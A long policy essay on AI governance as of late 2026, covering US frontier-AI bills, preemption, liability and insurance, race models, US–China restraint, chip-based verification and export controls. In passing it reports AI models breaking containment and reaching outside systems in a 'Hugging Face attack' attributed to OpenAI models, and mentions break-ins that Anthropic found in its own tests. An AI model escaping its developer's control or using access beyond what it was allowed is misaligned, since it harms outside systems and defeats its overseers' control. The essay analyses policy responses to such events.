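An audit that finds a serious danger achieves little if nobody can act on the finding. When the US government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June, it used export controls, which were designed for goods and technology going to foreigners. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls the result an abruptly imposed de facto licensing regime and argues that Congress urgently needs to write a proper one.

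| Proposal | What it could stop | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Deployment of dangerous models | The federal government | House bill, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, which Anthropic says it will revise |
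| Amodei's November principles | Release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk | The government, under a defined procedure | An essay, with no bill text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI permanently, and advanced development until federal rules exist | Congress | Introduced in September |

Anthropic's draft sets the strictest conditions for a court order. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must be foreseeable and near, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also threaten to harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's law. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

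A strict standard of proof works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a two-week suspension would cost a developer and its customers $3 billion, and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the model is dangerous. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.3 percent. If a court took "foreseeable and imminent" to mean more likely than not, it would refuse many suspensions that are worth their cost.

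Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, though he agrees that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. An official who could act on a 0.3 percent suspicion could stop almost any model, and Anthropic has some reason to worry about abuse because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and suspended its best models in June.

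In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. As a compromise, a law could allow a suspension of a few days on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence for each extension. That would limit the damage from both dangerous models and vindictive officials.

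Mowshowitz also says that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything under the draft's thresholds. He is probably right about the power to block, since the attack did far less than $1 billion in damage. But Cimino says the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is what happened at Hugging Face. Cimino adds that a court could halt internal use as well as release, and Mowshowitz accepts that this is a big improvement on earlier proposals.

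Amodei's November principles go further. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that they would require developers to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" when it appeared, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay, he complained that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, and that it contained none of the sensible measures in the essay. That is too harsh, because the draft includes outside evaluators and court orders. But he is right that a company's bill is better evidence of what it will accept than its chief executive's essay.

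Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. The dispute was over whether the Commerce Department should have a continuing power to seek court orders or developers should only have to disclose risks.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, instead of judging models one at a time. Common Dreams reports an argument for this kind of blanket ban from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably what dangers a model will pose, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously with official endorsement.

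A ban on superintelligence has a similar measurement problem, because a developer may not know that a model is superintelligent until after training it. The bill's temporary pause on advanced development avoids this problem by stopping work well before that point, but it would also stop much useful work.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and bills that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

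### Federal rules and state rules

Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24. The state could keep its stricter deadline if the federal law were a floor, meaning a minimum standard, but that deadline would be void if the federal law were a ceiling, meaning the strictest standard allowed.

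Technology companies want a ceiling to avoid having to follow many different state laws. Critics fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weaker national one. The Senate rejected one broad proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

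The order has had some effect through the courts. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and a court blocked enforcement three days after that, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado's lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

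OpenAI published its own proposal for national rules in June. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers object that the proposal describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the new system would need. If Congress passed a law in that form, state rules could end before the federal system meant to replace them was working.

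Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Trahan's revised bill would override only weaker state laws.

A strict Californian rule already binds every developer that does business in California, including all the leading American ones, so a single national rule has less of an advantage over state rules in curbing racing than it seems to. The case for a federal law is stronger for powers that states lack, such as access to classified intelligence about a threat. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would also be risky under deep uncertainty, since nobody could correct a badly chosen threshold until Congress acted again.

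### Suing developers

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under existing laws, mostly over harm to children, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) describe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Arkansas has asked for a halt to testing advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

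California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

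OpenAI has a point, whatever the merits of the case, because an order against one company would slow only that company. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does. But if Bonta wins, other developers will expect similar suits and may tighten their own testing.

Liability for damages should make developers more careful, because they have to pay for the harm they cause others. This works for accidents that a company can afford, but much less well for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company has.

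Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $20 trillion. A precaution that halves the risk costs $10 billion.

| Who is deciding | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected loss avoided by the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society | $20 trillion | $100 billion |
| The developer, if it has to pay all it can | $1 trillion | $5 billion |

The precaution is worth ten times what it costs, but the developer would lose money by taking it. If the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway, as in Gan's model, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to take the precaution. For liability to work, courts would also have to survive the disaster and trace it to one developer's model, which could be difficult if the attacker had used several.

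So the developer has to pay before the catastrophe, and one proposal is compulsory insurance. If the developer in the example had to buy $200 billion of cover at a price that matched the risk, the precaution would cut its yearly premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. That $1 billion saving and the $5 billion in the table add up to $6 billion, which is less than the precaution's $10 billion cost. The developer would need $1 trillion of cover for the precaution to be worth taking.

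Insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a common pool, but federal law caps their total liability at the size of that pool. Insurance could still help with smaller accidents, since insurers with money at stake have a reason to inspect their clients' safeguards and charge careless clients more.

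The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed another remedy, punitive damages for near misses. When a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk it took, while the developer still had money to pay. If one in 1,000 such accidents turned into a $20 trillion catastrophe, the right charge for each accident would be $20 billion.

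The charge depends on how often a near miss would lead to catastrophe, which nobody knows. It would be $200 billion if the rate were one in 100, but $2 billion if it were one in 10,000. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will be constitutional. A break-in that did $5 million of damage would usually support less than $50 million in punitive damages, a tiny fraction of the $20 billion.

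Heavy penalties for near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own test records, then published the findings. It might have searched less thoroughly if each discovery had cost $20 billion. A law could reduce this problem by setting much lower penalties for accidents a company reports promptly than for those it conceals.

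Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety law. Mowshowitz agrees. This makes sense for ordinary accidents, where a court can look at details that a regulator missed. Preventing a catastrophe has to rely mainly on rules made in advance.

### When a rule only slows useful work

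Regulation can also do harm if the technology would have been safe enough without it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race in *To regulate or not* to find out when that happens. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps and win a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a faster speed s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

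When the prize is close, it matters much more than what developers earn along the way. If both are unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They do better by both being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

But a lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so carelessness can spread even when both would be better off without it. In the model, safe behaviour wins out only if

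p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these limits, developers need a rule to get the result they would all prefer. The table applies the formulas to different speeds.

| Speed of an unsafe developer | A rule does harm if the risk is | A rule helps if the risk is | Developers are careful anyway if the risk is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | below 9% | 9% to 70% | above 70% |
| 1.5 | below 33% | 33% to 78% | above 78% |
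| 2 | below 50% | 50% to 83% | above 83% |
| 3 | below 67% | 67% to 89% | above 89% |

It may seem odd that a rule could do harm when the risk is 30 percent. The reason is that the model counts only what the developers gain and lose. Han and colleagues find the same limits when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the public is not in the calculation. Suppose that each setback also costs the public ten times what the developer loses. Adding that loss to the formula lowers the first limit to

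p > (s − 1) / (11s),

which is 3 percent instead of 33 percent when s is 1.5. For a technology that could harm many outsiders, the range in which regulation only gets in the way becomes very small.

When the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter more than winning, so careful developers tend to do well without a rule. If the risk is also low, they can even be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that case. A regulator would therefore need to know how close the prize is, which is one of the questions AGI experts disagree about most.

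The model includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe developer that gets caught earns nothing in that round. The chance of getting caught appears in neither formula above, because one round's earnings are trivial compared with a prize that is close to being won. California's $1 million fine is also trivial compared with such a prize.

### When customers already reward safety

Some safety work pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes lose the agency money and damage its reputation. Safety training makes them rarer, though with diminishing returns.

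Investing in safety saves an agency the cost of its own accidents, and its lower costs let it take business from the other agencies. This second incentive leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Competition improves safety here because an agency that cuts corners suffers the consequences itself, whereas in the race models competition reduces safety.

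The supplier of the model has a weaker incentive because it has to bargain for a share of the savings that its safety work brings to all its customers. If $1 million of extra training would save the agencies $1.5 million and the supplier could recover only half of that in higher fees, it would lose $250,000 by doing the work. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard corrects this for both suppliers and their customers. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard could reduce safety investment, but Tsoy doesn't find this effect when he includes competition among the customers. A very strict standard, however, lowers profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

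Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. He also assumes that the businesses using the model suffer from its mistakes and that more training data reliably reduces them. A hospital attacked with an AI model is not the developer's customer, so it can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor. The results therefore support leaving much of a chatbot's reliability to the market, but offer little evidence about cyberattacks or loss of control.

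### Capture, small firms and expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, argues that Amodei's proposals would give control of AI development to evaluators and institutions tied to Anthropic by funding and friendship. It overstates the case by describing the whole safety field as controlled by Anthropic. METR, for example, has publicly disagreed with the company about how dangerous its models are. But the ties are a good reason to have a public agency assign evaluators and bar those that have other business with the company.

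The 2026 drafts point to a different kind of capture, in which companies write rules weak enough for them to accept. Anthropic's high bar for court orders and OpenAI's detailed plans for preemption both fit that description. Lawmakers can't exclude companies from the process, because companies will always know the most about their own technology. But lawmakers can publish the companies' drafts, invite critics to respond, and commission tests from people the industry doesn't pay. Bullock also suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

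New rules are also easier for large companies to afford. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02 percent for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller companies. According to Baker Botts, it covers developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This exemption would protect most start-ups, so it is hard to argue that the framework is designed to put them out of business.

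The exemption also leaves a gap, because a small company could copy some of a frontier model's dangerous abilities at far lower cost. The law could close this gap by requiring a cheap screening test for any model near the frontier in cybersecurity or biology, and imposing the full duties only on models that fail it.

The lack of expertise in government is harder to fix. Amodei notes that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well. California's attorney general planned in 2025 to hire "an AI expert" and some investigative technologists, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A handful of people can't keep up with several developers that release new models every few weeks.

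A government can build this expertise if it pays for it. Britain's AISI tests the leading models and publishes results that developers take seriously. A House draft from June 2026 would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year in pay and computing, half of that would support 100 specialists. Licensed private evaluators could add many more, but the agency would still need enough of its own experts to recognise a bad evaluation.

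## Restraint between states

A court in California can order OpenAI to slow down, but it has no power over a developer in Hangzhou. No authority can bind both the United States and China, so each can limit the other's AI only through agreement, pressure or force.

States have more at stake than profit, because a state that comes second may fear for its ability to defend itself. States also spy on one another and sabotage one another's equipment, and they may misjudge who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war with each expecting to win.

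Governments don't fully control the race, either. In the United States, private companies set the pace of development, and a president who promised Beijing a slowdown would need new powers from Congress or the companies' consent to keep the promise.

### When restraint is stable

In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice in a deliberately simple way and take no side in the policy debate. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk reduction. Exactly one country develops AGI, receiving A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c. The countries know all these values and agree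 on them.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its expected winnings by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If g is larger than c, both countries accelerate, although each would be better off if both held back. If g is smaller than c, there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate. The table uses invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, so g is 20.

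| Shared loss, c | Both hold back | Both accelerate | Accelerating alone | Holding back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

In the second row, each country does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Given these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above g/c. This threshold falls from 67 percent when c is 30 to 20 percent when c is 100, so a country that fears a catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival to hold back.

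Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and a country can punish a rival for accelerating by accelerating too from then on. This makes restraint possible even in the first row. If both speeds are equally beneficial until AGI arrives, their formulas imply that restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving before anyone notices the cheating is below c/g, which here is one half. Inspectors then have 13 months to detect cheating if AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, but only three months if the chance is 20 percent. An agreement therefore needs faster inspections as AGI gets closer.

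Better safety research can also undermine restraint in this model. Suppose it cuts c from 30 to 15 in the one-round game. The loss is now smaller than g, so both countries accelerate and each gets 45 instead of 60.

The model may make racing look more sensible than it is, because it assumes that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, so a country adds no danger by joining a race that its rival has started. If joining instead raised the loss from 30 to 55, the second country would get 5 by joining and 10 by holding back. The model also assumes that both countries agree on c, which makes restraint look easier than it is. If Washington thought c was 10 and Beijing thought it was 30, Washington would accelerate, and Beijing's best reply would be to follow.

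### A catastrophe that deters nobody

One might expect a large enough shared danger to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect at all. Two states are close to deploying AGI worth V. Deploying it requires an investment of I and works safely with probability π. If it fails, each state loses D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

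(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader, and SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better when V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. The table uses invented values of I = 10, π = 0.6 and S = 0.

| Loss to each state in a catastrophe | A state prefers leading to following if V is above | Leading has a positive expected payoff if V is above | Deployment benefits the two states together if V is above |
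| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 17 | 217 | 417 |
| 600 | 17 | 417 | 817 |

Tan calls the range between 17 and 217 the "suicide region". Within it, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it would lose more by letting its rival deploy first. Doubling the size of the catastrophe widens the region. Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue.

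The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If both waited, safety research would have time to raise π, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. The same result holds in the RAND model, where c makes no difference to a country whose rival is certain to accelerate. The two models differ mainly in whether a state can ever expect its rival to wait.

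A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent. With D at 300, going first reduces its expected loss by 30, which is more than the investment of 10, so it would deploy AGI even if the technology were worth nothing.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because they don't change what the winner would gain. The events of 2026 fit this so far, since the summer's break-ins led the two governments to talk about AI but not to slow its development. But the break-ins did little damage, so they are a weak test of how governments would react to a serious disaster.

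### Six strategies

The main proposals for dealing with the rivalry make very different demands on a government.

| Strategy | Best argument for it | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win first, then be careful | A leader with time in hand can afford to stop and test | The leader knows how large its lead is and is willing to use it up |
| Refuse to race | If nobody can control the result, nobody wins | The rival holds back too, or joining the race would add enough danger to outweigh the chance of winning |
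| Speed up to steady relations | Better AI could help leaders avoid misjudging one another | The benefits come before the dangers |
| Threaten sabotage | States can deter a rival without trusting it | Each can recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it |
| Halt by treaty | Nobody can lose control of an AI that nobody builds | Inspectors can find secret projects |
| Build AGI jointly | The partners have nobody to race | No partner seizes control or starts a secret project |

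In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should win the race to AGI first. A healthy lead, he wrote, would let it "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. One advantage of this plan is that no foreign government has to agree at the start. Rendall and colleagues reply that China would have to let the United States win without starting a war, and then accept American rules or be overthrown. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States. The leading country also has to judge how much of its lead it can spend on safety work. If it thinks its lead is between 4 and 10 months, it can safely spend only 4.

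Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued against racing in 2025, and their 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall extends the argument. They name three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. If superintelligence could give one country dominance, its rival would have a strong reason to attack before that happened.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public behaviour that suggests an attempt to get there first. But a secret programme would not show up in public behaviour. Their argument mainly shows that a race is bad for everyone, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race anyway. The argument does more to change behaviour if it persuades governments that c is larger than g.

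The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AGI could reduce conflicts caused by misperception and miscalculation. It could also help states monitor arms agreements. But leaders would need AI they could trust in a crisis, and the race to build it would first give them less time to make decisions and make the balance of power harder to judge.

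Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. A rough estimate using Tan's model suggests that the threat would deter mostly through the damage sabotage would do to the leader's property. If sabotage has an even chance of preventing deployment, and so also the catastrophe, the value at which a state prefers to lead rises only from 17 to 33. If successful sabotage also destroys 100 worth of the leader's property, that value rises to 200.

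That damage also makes the threat dangerous to carry out. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, and they note doubts that cyberattacks would be enough. They think leaders might take the risk once a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. But by then it might be too late, and the two states might disagree about whether the AI was improving that fast.

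A treaty could halt frontier development everywhere. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that adversaries can agree on restraint. But the convention is a mixed precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Even a well-enforced halt may only delay superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware.

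A joint project would end the race by combining the competitors. In Gan's model, a single developer chooses the same pace as several developers under a common rule. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place. A country behind in AI would have a similar reason to refuse a joint project.

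Joint safety research is a more modest option, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if everything else fails. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. Governments would still have to limit the speed of development, since safer AI can make racing more attractive.

### Checking an agreement through chips

A treaty or a joint project needs a way to catch secret development. Frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than code. An inspection system could work like this:

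1. Inspectors establish which chips exist. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, many of them in Taiwan, so inspectors can compare the factories' records with buyers' records.
2. They establish where the chips are. Each chip has an identity in a registry, and inspectors visit data centres to check it. A chip can also answer a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing.
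3. They check what the chips are running. Data centres keep tamper-resistant records of their computing jobs, and inspectors rerun a random sample. If 1 percent of the jobs break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.
4. They look for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity use, equipment purchases, whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

Some verification methods work today. Satellites can spot very large data centres, which need conspicuous buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. In late 2025 Nvidia described optional software that can estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Methods for checking what the chips are running are much less mature, especially for cases where a state won't let inspectors see its models or military work. No rival states have tried a complete verification system.

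The registry misses smuggled chips and chips from factories that inspectors don't know about. A location check can't reveal who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Declared chips can also be used for forbidden work. Reinforcement learning, for example, can look very similar to serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

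Small sites are a problem for inspectors mainly when the training run is modest. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand such chips would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and would draw roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes. A run 100 times as large would take the same chips 79 years. Inspectors can therefore hope to catch a secret project at the frontier, but probably not one that is well behind it.

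Better algorithms make it easier every year to hide AI development that breaks the treaty. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. The treaty's limits would have to fall at a similar rate, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

Tan adds a problem that better inspection can't solve. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is far from AGI, the leading state has time to be careful. But if they report that the leader is almost finished, the trailing state may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with an agreement to share the prize.

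### Keeping a lead through export controls

The United States already restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

On 16 November the Commerce Department also tried to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator Head Topics. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

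The safety argument for export controls is that a longer lead gives American developers more time to test their models. Chips are also easier to control than ideas. But a lead in chips doesn't produce an equal lead in models. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, while Amodei puts Chinese models only 6 to 12 months behind. Both favour the controls, so neither is neutral, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate in opposite directions.

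The controls make development safer only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety. There is little sign that the US government intends to. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Bessent described the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a reason to keep the lead rather than give some of it up to work on safety.

Critics reply that the controls deepen the race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is already racing, and tighter controls make that belief more plausible. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and Bessent attributes the low demand for H200s to China's effort to do so. Outsiders would find it harder to count chips from Chinese factories, and smuggled chips would never appear in a registry. Controls meant to preserve the American lead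 could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify.

China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and that the country's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

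Still, American policy has not consistently aimed at winning. The government has loosened some controls, and Head Topics reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better chips exist. The United States could gain more from such a concession by asking China to accept inspections in return.

### Offering benefits in return for restraint

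A state has less reason to race if it will share in the benefits of its rival's AGI. In the first row of the RAND example, restraint fails because g is 20 and c is only 10. If the winner promised to transfer 20 to the loser, A would fall to 80 and B would rise to 40. Then g would fall to 10, equal to c, so a slightly larger transfer would make restraint stable.

Tan's model requires much more generous sharing than the RAND model. With a catastrophic loss of 300, the follower has to receive 48 percent of the value to close the suicide region. A 25 percent share would only raise the value at which a state prefers to lead from 17 to 33. Sharing can be modest in the RAND model because the fear of catastrophe also encourages both countries to hold back. That fear has no effect in Tan's model, so restraint has to come entirely from sharing.

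Other states might not believe a promise to share the benefits of AGI. A windfall clause relies on courts, but no court could force a state with superintelligence to pay. The benefits would therefore have to start before AGI arrives. The United States could offer China more chips on condition that they stay in data centres that both countries inspect. If either country broke the agreement, it would lose access at once.

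Sharing access to AI can also spread the capability it was meant to control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing the results of AI, such as new medicines, would be safer than sharing the model that discovered them, but a state worried about its security may not accept those results in place of the capability itself.

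Some states without frontier developers, such as Malaysia and Brazil, host data centres that inspectors would need to visit. These states could allow inspections in return for easier access to chips.

### Who would control a joint project

A joint project would share power among its members at first, but it would also put the world's most capable AI in one place. If its directors or one member state seized control, no rival project could resist them. There would also be no independent competitor to notice the project's mistakes.

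Voting rules can reduce the danger but not remove it. Requiring unanimity lets any member demand concessions before allowing an urgent repair, while majority rule lets a coalition use the AI against the other members. One possible compromise is to require unanimous consent to train or deploy a more capable model, but let any member order a temporary halt. This would slow the project, which may be acceptable if it has no rivals.

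The members would also have to plan for a break-up. A government that left would take its trained staff and much of their knowledge with it. If the project collapsed shortly before reaching AGI, several states would be almost equally close to it, and precautions in the race models are weakest when competitors are this close. States could avoid some of these dangers by keeping separate projects under common limits, but they would then need more inspections.

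### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are a long way from any of these agreements. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Xi and Trump agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington that week to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

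The United States and China even used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still referred to AI.

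According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the November meeting that the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

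The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

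Much depends on what "involved" means. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may have no real chance to reject it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. The understanding could still make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said the competition would continue.

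The incident channel also lacks important details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in the same article that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty, because about a week passed before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, American officials might have had nothing useful to say over the channel for days.

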